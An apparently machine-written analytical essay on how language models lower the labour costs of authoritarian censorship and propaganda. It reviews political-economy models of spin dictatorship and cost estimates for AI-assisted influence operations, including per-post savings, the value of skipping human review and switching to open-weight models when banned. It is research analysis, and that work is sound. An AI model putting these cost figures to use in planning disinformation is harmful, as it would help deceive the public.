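# How cheap language generation changes what authoritarian information control costs

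## What does it cost an autocrat to control information?

Information control is everything a regime does to shape what people read, say and know. It includes withholding information from the public (censorship) and spreading the regime's preferred version of events (propaganda). Autocrats, rulers the public cannot remove in a free election, use it to stay in power. It has always taken a lot of labour, because people have to write the praise, read the complaints and decide which ones to delete. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write and read text very cheaply. How much that helps an autocrat depends on what the labour consisted of and on the other costs of information control.

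### Fear and spin

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman divide modern autocracies into two types. A fear dictatorship relies mainly on open repression, which the ruler wants people to know about. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, for example, mocked rulers who killed their enemies in secret and boasted that his regime did it on television. A spin dictatorship relies mainly on persuading the public that the leader is competent, and it limits or hides its violence. Guriev and Treisman consider Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore the pioneer of this method. Lee co-opted the shareholders of the main media companies, left censorship to the companies' boards, and sued when a journalist still strayed.

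Autocrats have come to rely more on spin and less on violence. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) compiles estimates of political killings under leaders who came to power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. The share of leaders with more than ten such killings a year fell from 62 percent among those who started in the 1980s to 28 percent among those who started in the 2000s. Records of state violence are incomplete, but human rights groups now watch more closely, which should have pushed the later figure up.

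A spin dictator depends on performance legitimacy, which is public acceptance of a regime because it seems to govern well. Guriev and Treisman found evidence of this concern in leaders' speeches. Words about economic performance made up 2.28 percent of the speech of five spin dictators, compared with 0.99 percent for seven fear dictators and 1.87 percent for six democratic leaders. The sample is small and hand-picked, though the gap between the two kinds of dictator is wide. Performance legitimacy is hard to protect in a downturn because people who have just lost their jobs know about it whatever the evening news reports. An informed elite, the minority who know how well the ruler performs, could also tell everyone else, and Guriev and Treisman have built a formal model around the ruler's need to keep them quiet.

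Regimes can change type. In Project Syndicate, Guriev dates Russia's change to 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine failed to bring a quick victory and Vladimir Putin replaced spin with comprehensive censorship and crude repression. The change had been under way for some time, and according to Meduza's *Putin’s ‘fear dictatorship’* (2023), Guriev and Treisman had warned of it in a book they submitted before the invasion.

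### The tools

Margaret Roberts's *Censored* (2018), a study of the Chinese internet, sets out the standard classification of censorship into fear, friction and flooding.

Fear is censorship by threat of punishment. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts 2017) explains that the Chinese authorities aim it mostly at journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings, and that ordinary users seldom face punishment for a post. Ordinary users instead encounter friction, which makes information slow, expensive or awkward to reach without banning it outright. The Great Firewall, the system that blocks selected foreign websites from inside China, works this way. Anyone can get round it with a VPN, a program that routes traffic through a server elsewhere, yet in surveys only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents reported using one. Most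 of those who knew they could get round the firewall but didn't said that they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear. Flooding means publishing so much material that unwelcome information is hard to find. Roberts likens friction and flooding to a tax on information. People with money, education and a strong interest in politics still go to the trouble of getting it, while most others read something else.

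Propaganda overlaps with flooding, but it can also persuade people, and it can discourage protest even among those who don't believe it by displaying the regime's strength. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Authoritarian Propaganda*, therefore treat signalling as a separate function from persuasion. Co-optation is buying the silence or support of people who could speak against the regime. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. Repression covers arrest, prosecution and violence, and spin dictators like to disguise it as ordinary law enforcement. Guriev and Treisman list charges against opposition figures ranging from corruption to illegal elk hunting.

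These tools work together. In the research review *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) points out that repressing one journalist reduces sensitive coverage and may also push other journalists to write more favourably about the regime.

Every method an autocrat uses to control information has a cost. The costs of bribes, police and prisons have little to do with language. The other five costs are producing text, reading and screening what other people write, distributing the regime's own material, public backlash, and the regime's loss of honest information.

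### Writing by hand

The best evidence on the cost of producing text comes from the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province, which an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 social media posts from these emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). People had written the posts on government orders and passed them off as ordinary opinion.

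Chinese internet users call such writers the "50-cent party", after an apparently false rumour that the state pays them half a yuan (about $0.08) per post. More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, accounted for 99.3 percent of the posts, and King and colleagues found no sign that the writers were paid anything on top of their salaries. They also searched for automated accounts and concluded that a person had written each post.

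The posts were simple. In a random sample of 200, the researchers found no arguments, although journalists and scholars had assumed that the 50-cent party argued with the government's critics. They classed about 80 percent of the leaked posts as cheerleading: tributes to revolutionary martyrs, inspirational slogans, and declarations of love for China. The posts also came in bursts. One burst in 2013 followed riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang. At 5:30 p.m. on the day of the burst, the district sent an email about popular posts on the unrest. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts, on topics including local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was distraction, which makes this a case of flooding, but they could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

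The researchers' estimate of about 448 million posts across China in 2013 has become the standard figure, but it is worth checking because it is extrapolated from one district. The archive contained 30,215 posts for a single year, from 202 of the 1,031 accounts in the district that seemed to exist only for this work. Scaling up in proportion to all 1,031 accounts gave 154,216 posts, or 0.531 per internet user in the district. The researchers applied that rate to Jiangxi, which gave 10.65 million posts, and then extended the provincial result to China's 617.58 million internet users.

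The last step of the calculation is inconsistent. The calculation uses about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi to reach the provincial total, but divides by 14.68 million to turn that total back into a rate, which raises the rate to 0.7255. Applying the district's own rate to the whole country gives about 328 million posts. Both this figure and the original estimate also assume that other places behaved like Zhanggong. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "hundreds of millions a year".

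Even at the rumoured eight cents a post, 448 million posts would have cost about $36 million, a small sum for a state the size of China. The main burden was the working time of officials who had other jobs to do, and of the people who collected their reports and passed them up the hierarchy.

### Reading by hand

Censorship needed a larger dedicated workforce. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) studied it as both users and site operators. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted posts on randomly assigned subjects and recorded which ones the sites published. They also set up their own social media site in China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it properly.

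Two-thirds of the 100 sites automatically held back some posts for review, usually because they contained words on a list. This worked badly because keywords are a poor guide to meaning, since a call to join a protest and a complaint about one can share most of their vocabulary. To compensate, the sites used human censors, who read the held posts, generally within a day or two. The censors also went through posts already online and deleted the forbidden ones within about 24 hours.

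The support staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. King and colleagues used that ratio to estimate that firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting government censors and internet police. The range implies some 1.25 billion users, about twice China's online population at the time, so it presumably counts accounts rather than people, and it is rough in any case. King put the total for government and companies at 100,000 to 200,000 in The World's *Harvard researchers went undercover to reveal Chinese censorship tactics on the Internet* (2014). Companies paid much of the wage bill under this system of delegated censorship, in which the state sets the rules and private platforms enforce them.

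Employing many censors and propagandists is a political risk as well as an expense. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, observes that dictators have always depended on such workers, who may shirk, steal, lie, leak or conspire. Rulers protect themselves by hiring for loyalty over talent, and then have to govern with less capable people. Emails from Zhanggong's propaganda office leaked, although King and colleagues could not establish how.

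### Distribution, backlash and lost information

Text helps a regime only if people see it. King and colleagues estimate that a little over half of the fabricated posts went onto government websites. The other 212 million or so went onto commercial platforms, where they made up roughly 0.27 percent of about 80 billion posts a year. With so small a share, timing matters a great deal, which may be why the posts came in bursts. A regime can also buy prominence or take it. Montesinos's bribes bought access to the television stations' existing audiences. In research that Talgatova reviews, regime-affiliated accounts produced 42.5 percent of the trending videos on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

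An autocrat who is caught censoring risks a backlash. Visible censorship shows people that the government has something to hide, as Roberts told the political scientist Henry Farrell (Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*), and gives them a reason to look for it. Her main example is China's sudden block of Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Use of Instagram from the mainland fell, but Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs believe the block also prompted millions of VPN downloads. People who had installed a VPN to get their photographs back could now also reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, and use of those sites from China rose.

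Visible violence can do an autocrat even more damage. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to unarmed protesters killed more than 25 people. The crackdown set off further mobilisation at home in 30 percent of the cases, and members of the security forces defected in 17 percent. Still, neither happened in more than half of the cases, and Roberts grants that open censorship often scares people into silence. A fear dictator can accept these risks. Exposure is worse for a spin dictator, whose method depends on the public not noticing it. Much of the public doesn't notice. In polling data from more than 120 countries, people without a university degree were more likely than graduates to believe that their media were free in places where the press was censored, and the gap reached almost eight percentage points.

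Finally, controlling information can leave the ruler poorly informed. People who fear punishment stop reporting bad news, and a censor who deletes every complaint also deletes the evidence that a local official is corrupt or incompetent. China's central government has to supervise 2,862 county-level divisions and more than 40,000 townships. King and colleagues think the need for such evidence explains why, in their 2014 experiment, sites published harsh criticism of leaders and policies while censors removed posts about protests and other gatherings, including posts that took the government's side. Later studies qualify the finding. Talgatova describes research in which Chinese censors tolerated complaints about performance more readily than challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule. Rulers who don't hear criticism can make serious mistakes. Guriev attributes Putin's misjudgement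 of Ukraine in 2022 partly to a lack of critical feedback.

### Where a language model cuts the bill

Of the five costs, a language model directly lowers two, those of producing text and reading it. Roberts recalled in an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that censorship was "mostly a human task" when she and Jennifer Pan began studying it, and Pan expects AI to reduce the cost of producing information to zero. Strictly, an inference cost remains, which is the computing cost of running a trained model to produce or read text. Developers spend heavily to train a model once, but the marginal cost of each further post it writes or checks is very small because it takes little computer time. A regime that rents a model from a company depends on that company, which can cut off access. An open-weight model removes this dependence because anyone can download its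 files, run them on their own machines and alter them, for example to strip out political restrictions. The regime's opponents can do so as easily as the regime. Pan is less sure about the net saving on reading, because the same models that help censors sort through text also add to the amount they have to sort. She also notes that readers' attention is as limited as before.

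## What do models of spin dictatorship predict when words become cheap?

When text becomes cheap to write and read, a regime can spend the savings elsewhere, and its critics and the public may change their behaviour in response. Political economists study these effects with mathematical models in which a ruler divides a budget between propaganda, censorship, bribes and police. Most of these models predate ChatGPT, so applying them to language models requires inferring which cost in each one a language model would lower.

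### The ruler's budget

*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models a ruler who is either competent or incompetent at promoting growth and defending the country. The ruler and an informed elite know which, but everyone else has to infer it. The public can overthrow the ruler, but the elite is too small to do so alone.

Each year the economy does well or badly, and it does well more often under a competent ruler. The ruler decides how much income to leave to the public and divides the rest among propaganda, censorship and rewards for members of the elite who keep quiet. Each member of the elite then takes the reward or speaks out. The public sees its living standards, whether the propaganda is convincing, and any critical message that gets past the censors. If the propaganda is unconvincing or even one critical message gets through, the public knows that the ruler is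 incompetent and revolts. If neither happens, people judge the ruler by their living standards.

A competent ruler spends nothing on manipulation, since the elite has nothing to expose and true claims of competence are convincing without any spending. An incompetent ruler has to fake the evidence, and the money spent on this lowers living standards. In a 2016 draft, Guriev and Treisman add that manipulation can also reduce public services, because police who are intimidating journalists have less time to solve crimes. An incompetent ruler can at best pass for a competent one who has had a bad year. The ruler can do this only in a good year, by leaving the public what it would have had in a bad one and spending the difference, or windfall, on manipulation.

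The manipulation works if no critical message gets out and the propaganda convinces people, so its chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. Guriev and Treisman's main results follow from this. Propaganda complements both censorship and co-optation, meaning that using it with either one makes both tools more effective, because convincing propaganda is useless if a critic exposes it. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes, because a ruler who has paid the whole elite to keep quiet has nothing left to censor.

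The results can be stated with four quantities, written here in simpler letters than the paper's: *w* is the windfall, *f* is the cost of fully convincing propaganda, *c* is the cost of blocking every message from the elite, and *s* is the full price of the elite's silence. That price equals the total loss to these informed citizens if an incompetent ruler stays in office. Speaking out makes a difference only when propaganda succeeds, because the public revolts anyway when it fails. The ruler therefore needs to pay a bribe of only *s* multiplied by the probability that propaganda succeeds.

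The model has two equilibria in which an incompetent ruler can survive. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone.) In the first, the ruler pays the whole elite and spends the rest on propaganda, and the manipulation works with probability *w*/(*f* + *s*). This equilibrium requires *w* to be less than 4*c*/(1 + *s*/*f*), since otherwise the ruler would rather censor than pay. In the second, the whole elite speaks out, the ruler splits the windfall equally between propaganda and censorship, and the manipulation works with probability *w*²/(4*fc*). This equilibrium requires *s* to be more than twice *f* and *w* to be small relative to *c*, since otherwise the ruler would rather pay than censor. For some values both equilibria exist, and then the ruler always does better by paying the elite.

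Which of the two occurs depends on what members of the elite expect of each other. If a few defect, the ruler no longer has to bribe them and spends the money on more censorship and propaganda. More censorship makes speaking out less useful to the rest, but more propaganda makes it more useful, because the public is less likely to learn the truth any other way. If the second effect is stronger, the defections spread until nobody takes bribes. Guriev and Treisman use this to explain why similar regimes differ. In 2013 Freedom House rated Iran's limits on internet content the strictest in the world and Morocco's among the least restrictive, on a par with Japan's. Morocco's monarchy has long preferred patronage. The contrast fits the model but doesn't test it, because the two countries were chosen to illustrate it.

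Policing makes revolt less attractive, but the ruler does better to spend the money on information control as long as either equilibrium exists. When neither exists, the ruler buys just enough policing to make the elite less interested in regime change and therefore cheaper to bribe. This result assumes that force is expensive. If the ruler could afford enough police to make revolt pointless, the ruler would rely on policing alone.

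### Cheaper propaganda

Guriev and Treisman predict that when *f*, the cost of convincing propaganda, falls, a regime will tend to shift from co-opting its critics to censoring them. The public becomes more likely to believe the ruler, so a critic's message makes more difference. Members of the elite then ask for more money to withhold that message, which makes co-optation harder to sustain.

Whether language models lower *f* is a separate question. The parameter *f* is the total cost of convincing people, which includes faking evidence and reaching an audience as well as writing. A language model that writes posts for almost nothing lowers *f* only by the amount that writing used to cost.

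Even a large fall in *f* may give a regime little extra control. In a hypothetical example, not taken from the papers, each unit of control over the public requires one unit of propaganda, at a price of 1, and one unit of censorship, at a price of 3. A budget of 100 then buys 25 units of control. If the price of propaganda falls to 0.1, the same budget buys only about 32, because censorship still costs 3 per unit. Even free propaganda would raise the total only to about 33. If both prices fall tenfold, the budget buys 250.

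The example assumes fixed proportions, but Guriev and Treisman's model does not. The table below uses their formulas with similar numbers, also invented: a windfall of 100, a cost of 100 for fully convincing propaganda, and costs of 300 each for complete censorship and the elite's full silence.

| | Units of control in fixed proportions | Chance that manipulation works, with co-optation | Chance that manipulation works, with censorship |
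|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 25 | 25% | 8% |
| Propaganda ten times cheaper | 32 | 32% | 30% |
| Propaganda and censorship both ten times cheaper | 250 | The ruler switches to censorship | 100% |

With co-optation, the model behaves just like the fixed-proportions example, except that the limiting input is the elite's silence. At the original prices, the ruler spends 25 of a budget of 100 on propaganda and 75 on bribes. After propaganda becomes ten times cheaper, the ruler spends about 3 on propaganda and 97 on bribes, so almost all of the saving goes to the elite.

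A ruler who censors gains more, because the savings on propaganda pay for more censorship. The chance of success rises from 8 to 30 percent, but it then runs into the same kind of limit. Propaganda is already fully convincing at a cost of 10, and the other 90 blocks only 30 percent of the elite's messages. (Guriev and Treisman assume that fully convincing propaganda is out of the ruler's reach, so this figure extends their model beyond the cases they solved.)

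Cheaper propaganda can leave the ruler worse off. Suppose that fully convincing propaganda and complete censorship each cost 200, while the windfall is still 100 and the elite's silence still costs 300. Only the co-optation equilibrium exists, and manipulation works 20 percent of the time. Halving the cost of propaganda raises that rate to 25 percent if the elite still accepts bribes. But it also creates a censorship equilibrium, in which manipulation works only 12.5 percent of the time. The ruler cannot choose which equilibrium the elite settles on.

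### Cheaper censorship, and the limits of belief

A fall in *c*, the cost of censorship, also has mixed effects. A ruler who is already censoring becomes more likely to survive, as long as the equilibrium holds. But Guriev and Treisman also find, in a result they call paradoxical, that an incompetent ruler is better off with a very ineffective censorship apparatus. Expensive censorship keeps the ruler committed to co-optation, which works better, and a fall in *c* removes that commitment by making censorship tempting.

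Good news also becomes less believable when people know that the ruler can easily silence critics, because they then learn little from the absence of criticism. The model sets an exact limit on how much manipulation they will tolerate, as another invented example shows. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent, that the economy does badly one year in ten under a competent ruler, and that it does well four years in ten under an incompetent one. A citizen sees low living standards, convincing propaganda and no criticism. The ruler may be competent and unlucky, which has a probability of 5 percent. Or the ruler may be incompetent and have manipulated the news after a good year, which has a probability of 20 percent multiplied by the chance that manipulation works.

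Suppose revolting is worthwhile when the chance that the ruler is competent is below 40 percent, because a replacement would be competent half the time and the revolt itself has a cost. If manipulation works 37.5 percent of the time, the citizen should put that chance at 40 percent, so manipulation that works more often leads to revolt. Manipulation stays below this limit in most of the table, but not in the last row, where both propaganda and censorship are cheap. When manipulation always works, the citizen puts the chance of competence at 20 percent and revolts. The ruler would like to promise restraint, but citizens cannot see how much the regime spends on manipulation, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

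Applying this reasoning to language models is an inference, but it follows directly from the paper's conditions. A large fall in the cost of both propaganda and censorship could destroy the equilibrium the ruler depends on. People would then revolt after any bad year, even under a competent ruler. The remedy in the model is policing, so a spin dictator whose propaganda and censorship had become too effective would turn to force.

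In a version of the model that runs over several years, the limit is lower. A ruler's reputation improves with each year in office only if successful deception is rarer than honest bad luck, which with the same numbers means that manipulation must have less than a 25 percent chance of working. At exactly 25 percent, the public's estimate of the chance that the ruler is competent stays at 50 percent from year to year. Cheaper propaganda makes a 32 percent chance of successful manipulation possible. That makes the ruler safer in any one year, but the public's estimate falls to 44 percent after one year and 38 percent after two, which is low enough for a revolt.

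These results depend on citizens reasoning correctly about how often the regime deceives them. People who underestimate its ability to manipulate would go on believing it past the ceiling, and the ruler would keep more of the gains.

### A ruler who needs bad news

In Guriev and Treisman's model, censorship costs money. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021), the drawback is that censorship also hides bad news from the government. Conditions in the country are either good or bad, and the government wants citizens to cooperate either way. It decides in advance how much bad news to block and how its propaganda will respond to events. Once it sees whether bad news has got out, it decides whether to pay for repression, which forces people to cooperate.

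Suppose, again with invented numbers, that conditions are good 40 percent of the time and that citizens cooperate willingly if they think the chance of good conditions is at least 50 percent. The government's best choice is to block two-thirds of bad news. Citizens then hear no bad news 80 percent of the time, and conditions are good in half of those cases, which is just enough for them to cooperate. In the other 20 percent of cases, bad news gets out and the government represses. If the government blocked more, hearing no bad news would no longer reassure people, and the government would have to admit some bad news in its propaganda to remain credible.

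When censorship is at the level that is best for the regime, propaganda doesn't need to persuade anyone. State television can praise the leader every night whatever happens, and citizens learn nothing from it. Gehlbach and colleagues offer this as an explanation for one-sided Russian coverage of Ukraine, which looks like a mistake if propaganda has to mix truth with lies to persuade.

This suggests that language models will change nothing by making propaganda cheaper, because its content was already uninformative. Cheaper censorship will also change nothing for a regime that can already block as much as it wants, but it will help one that can't. Gehlbach and colleagues consider a new technology that temporarily limits how much the government can censor. If the government in the example could censor at most 30 percent of bad news, bad news would get out 42 percent of the time, and the government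 would have to repress that often until its censors caught up. Language models could help the censors catch up, or they could help opponents get ahead again.

Software that deletes complaints could also summarize them for officials, which might solve the ruler's information problem. Gehlbach and colleagues test a version of the model in which the government sees some of the news that it hides from the public. They find that the government may censor more and use its private information to decide when to repress, but its overall payoff stays the same. This surprising result depends on the assumption that the government uses bad news only to time its repression. A real government also needs bad news to supervise local officials.

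In a revised version of the paper, Gehlbach and colleagues also find that propaganda is uninformative when the government can censor precisely. When censorship is prone to error and repression is expensive, propaganda has to carry some real information. More accurate machine censors would therefore allow less informative propaganda, though this prediction doesn't cover its volume.

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) re-examines the economist Ronald Wintrobe's old argument that repression makes rulers less secure by hiding discontent from them. Under heavy repression, the opposition doesn't know how popular the ruler is either.

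### The price of support

In *A Price Theory of Propaganda*, Albrecht (2026) treats political support as something a ruler buys with patronage, public services and policy concessions. Some people will support the ruler for very little, while others want more. In an autocracy the ruler is the only buyer, which economists call a monopsony. To win over an additional, more reluctant supporter, the ruler has to offer more to everyone, including those who would have settled for less.

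Propaganda makes compliance less distasteful, so people require less payment for their support. If it reduces the payment per person by $1, it saves $10 million in a regime with ten million supporters and $100,000 in one with a hundred thousand. The ruler should keep adding propaganda until the next piece costs as much as it saves. When propaganda becomes cheaper, the ruler therefore produces more of it, and the returns are higher in large countries. Albrecht reports cross-country patterns consistent with the model, though the effect of population is modest.

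Albrecht's model and Guriev and Treisman's seem to contradict each other because they describe different people. Albrecht's supporters respond to propaganda themselves. In Guriev and Treisman's model, cheaper propaganda raises the price of the elite's cooperation, because the informed elite already know the truth and can charge more for keeping quiet when the public is easier to fool. A regime could therefore spend less on keeping its ordinary supporters and more on paying its well-informed critics to keep quiet.

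The models also differ on violence. In Guriev and Treisman's model, the ruler turns to repression when information control has failed. Albrecht finds that coercion and propaganda are complements, because coercion increases what the ruler saves through propaganda and forces people to consume propaganda they would otherwise reject. *The Dictator's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Persuasion works better when opponents face harsher punishment and when repression has removed the most sceptical citizens from the audience. If the last two models are right, cheap propaganda will make repression more attractive, even to a regime whose propaganda is working.

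In the model in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, when people choose which sources to listen to, the ruler can do no better than address everyone at once. This casts doubt on the common expectation that regimes will gain a great deal by using AI to write a different message for each citizen. The result is about persuasion in general, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. The result would not hold where the regime decided what each person saw.

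*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) models the effect of AI on persuasion directly, but in a democracy. Leaders need majority support for each policy and don't know which policy they will want next. Moving opinion is expensive, and disproportionately so for large shifts. An unchallenged leader therefore prefers a public that is close to evenly divided. Reversing a policy means changing the minds of 2 percent of the public if 52 percent support it, but 30 percent if 80 percent do. When persuasion becomes cheaper, the leader moves the public towards an even split faster. When two rivals alternate in power, each also has a reason to move opinion too far for the other to reverse, which can make the public less divided.

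The model applies only loosely to autocracies, because an autocrat does not need a majority for every decision. But it suggests that a ruler who can shift opinion cheaply may prefer a public whose views are easy to reverse over a devoted one.

### More channels, or cheaper control

The models so far leave out that someone who wants the regime gone may still stay at home unless enough others turn out. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models this problem. In the model, a regime falls if enough citizens join an uprising, but they are unsure how many it would take. Each citizen receives imperfect information about the regime's strength, and the regime spends resources to make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know this, but they can't fully separate the truth from the bias.

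New information technology can affect this contest in two ways. First, it can make each source of information more precise without changing the number of sources. This helps the regime if the sources become precise enough. People rely more heavily on a source they think is accurate, so a regime that can bias it influences them more with the same effort.

New technology can also increase the number of sources. Citizens then have more information in total, and the regime has more to manipulate. Edmond finds that this makes the regime easier to overthrow unless information control has strong economies of scale, meaning that the cost of manipulation grows much more slowly than the number of sources.

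Language models may create this exception. A state that had to employ more people for every new website or social network had weak economies of scale. A trained model can write for a thousand outlets at little more than the cost of writing for one, and can read them just as cheaply. One can infer from Edmond's result that if writing and reading were the only costs, more channels would no longer favour the opposition. But to manipulate a source, the state must also gain control of it, by buying a newspaper, pressuring a platform or building an account that people trust. Language models reduce those costs much less, and the state often has to pay them again for each new outlet.

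### Predictions to test

Talgatova recommends that researchers study censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression as one system. The models give a practical reason to do so, because when one tool gets cheaper, the main effect can be on how much a regime uses the others. For example, a study that only counted automated posts would miss a shift from bribery to censorship. The table lists testable predictions and separates the papers' results from inferences about language models.

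| Prediction | Where it comes from | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper propaganda moves regimes from buying critics to censoring them | Guriev and Treisman's own result | Regimes automate propaganda and go on paying the same elites |
| Cheap text alone adds little control, while cheap text and cheap censorship together add much more | Inference from the budget example and Guriev and Treisman's formulas | Regimes gain a great deal from automated writing while censorship stays expensive |
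| Very cheap manipulation makes official good news less credible | Inference from Guriev and Treisman's conditions for belief | People trust official news just as much after learning how cheaply the regime can produce it |
| Better censorship reduces repression only where a regime had been unable to censor enough | Inference from Gehlbach and colleagues' result on new technology | Repression falls just as much in regimes that could already censor what they wanted |
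| Propaganda and coercion increase together | Albrecht's own result, and that of *The Dictator's Dilemma* | Regimes that expand propaganda use less coercion as a result |
| More channels weaken a regime unless control has strong economies of scale | Edmond's own result; the claim that language models supply those economies is an inference | Regimes become more secure as channels multiply, even though each new one costs as much to control as the last |

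## How much does a language model save a propagandist?

Guriev and Treisman's predictions depend on how far the total cost of convincing propaganda falls, and writing is only part of that total. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives the first formal estimate of how much a language model saves on the writing. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion, often through fake accounts. Musser's model covers the short posts and comments that such operations publish in bulk, but leaves out the cost of the accounts that publish them.

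### The price of a post

Someone who earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour costs *w*/*L* dollars per post. Musser took ranges for both from reporting on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election, had advertised jobs at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg publication Fontanka got a job offer from a similar outfit, Cyber Front Z, which paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments per shift. Older reports described a pace of only five or six tweets an hour. Musser sampled at random from these ranges and got an average of $0.44 per post, with a minimum of $0.06 and a maximum of $1.91.

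In a human-machine team, the model drafts posts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects them. The person gets through drafts *α* times as fast as they could write posts, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable. Each draft also has an inference cost, *IC*. The team is cheaper than a human writer when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

The left side is the cost of producing and reviewing one draft, divided by *p* because the team also pays for the drafts it throws away.

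Suppose that reviewing is five times as fast as writing, half of the drafts are usable and each draft costs one cent to generate. Reviewing a draft then costs 8.8 cents, a fifth of the 44 cents it costs to write a post by hand, so each draft costs 9.8 cents in total. The team needs two drafts per usable post, so a post costs about 20 cents, about 55 percent less than one written by hand. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the saving rises only to about 60 percent, because nearly all of the remaining cost is human review.

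Musser tried values of *α* between 2 and 10 and found that a model becomes worthwhile, on average, once about 25 percent of its drafts are usable. With a highly reliable model, the saving reaches about 70 percent. On a campaign of ten million posts, a model whose drafts are usable three-quarters of the time would save about $3 million, with a 95 percent range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted more than that, about 17 million tweets, by the end of 2021.

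The weakest input is *α*, which Musser took from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. Checking a line of code is a different task from checking a tweet, and *α* accounts for most of the uncertainty about the break-even point.

Another problem is that the wages are Russian. Musser was reassured that $0.44 was close to the pay of China's "50-cent party", but its members were rumoured to earn only about eight US cents a post. At that rate, the saving in the example is only 35 percent when a draft costs one cent to generate, and almost 58 percent when inference becomes ten times cheaper. Falling model prices therefore matter more where labour is cheap, but there is less money to save. Even if writing had been free, China could have saved at most $36 million a year, which is what its fabricated posts would have cost at eight cents each.

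Musser also found that a state has little reason to train its own model for propaganda. He assumes that training one from scratch costs $4.6 million, while adapting an existing open-weight model costs $600 and yields a model whose drafts are usable 85 percent of the time. Even if every draft from the custom model were usable, it would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. China may produce that many in a year, but many separate offices write them, and none would recover the investment alone.

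Open-weight models also limit what AI companies can achieve by banning propagandists. Musser assumed that a banned user loses between half an hour and two hours getting back in. If no other model were available, a company would need about a 4 percent chance of catching each output to make human writers cheaper again. But if 70 percent of an open-weight model's drafts are usable, compared with 75 percent for the company's model, the propagandist can switch, and bans add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

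### Better models and no reviewer

Musser estimated the average inference cost at about one cent per post, using 2023 prices. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared prices for news articles. A Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day would cost $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro could generate the same number for $0.30, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3 could do it on a rented machine for $9.

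That comes to between 0.1 and 3 cents per article. An article is about 20 times as long as the posts in Musser's model, so a post would cost less than 0.2 cents on either system. Any further fall in prices by 2026 hardly matters to an operation that keeps its reviewers. In the worked example, the saving would be 60 percent even if inference were free.

Better writing from the model helps a propagandist more. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people to tell AI text from human text in a simulated election campaign. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time, and people judged text by Llama 3 and Gemini to be human more often than they did human-written text. A convincing post can still be unusable if it makes the wrong point. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the models of 2026 write better, so probably close to 100 percent of the short posts a model produces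 are usable when it doesn't refuse the request. Most of the 13 models wrote the requested text, though Llama 2 and Google's Gemma often refused.

The table applies these changes to the worked example, in which a person reviews five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

| How the operation writes | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | $0.44 | None |
| A person reviews, half of drafts usable, one cent per draft | $0.196 | 55% |
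| The same, at a tenth of a cent per draft | $0.178 | 60% |
| A person reviews, every draft usable, a tenth of a cent per draft | $0.089 | 80% |
| Nobody reviews, a tenth of a cent per draft | $0.001 | 99.8% |

If no one reviews the posts, the text costs almost nothing, but some bad posts will get through. Musser expected most operations to keep a reviewer, except where the aim is distraction and the quality of each post doesn't matter. The Zhanggong propaganda office's slogans and tributes to martyrs would fit that exception.

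Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad post would do to the operation. In the example, reviewing 100 drafts costs $8.80. If one draft is bad, review saves money only when publishing that draft would do more than $8.80 of damage. An account with hundreds of thousands of followers is worth protecting at that price, unlike a throwaway account. As models make fewer mistakes, operations have less reason to pay for review, and a lone operator can run many more cheap accounts.

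### A propaganda site that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, before and after its operators adopted a language model. The site posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from a few sites, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. Around 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. Researchers can date the change because they published some articles with the model's notes still in them. One note was a disclaimer that GPT-3 had generated the article and that its views might not be those of Fox News.

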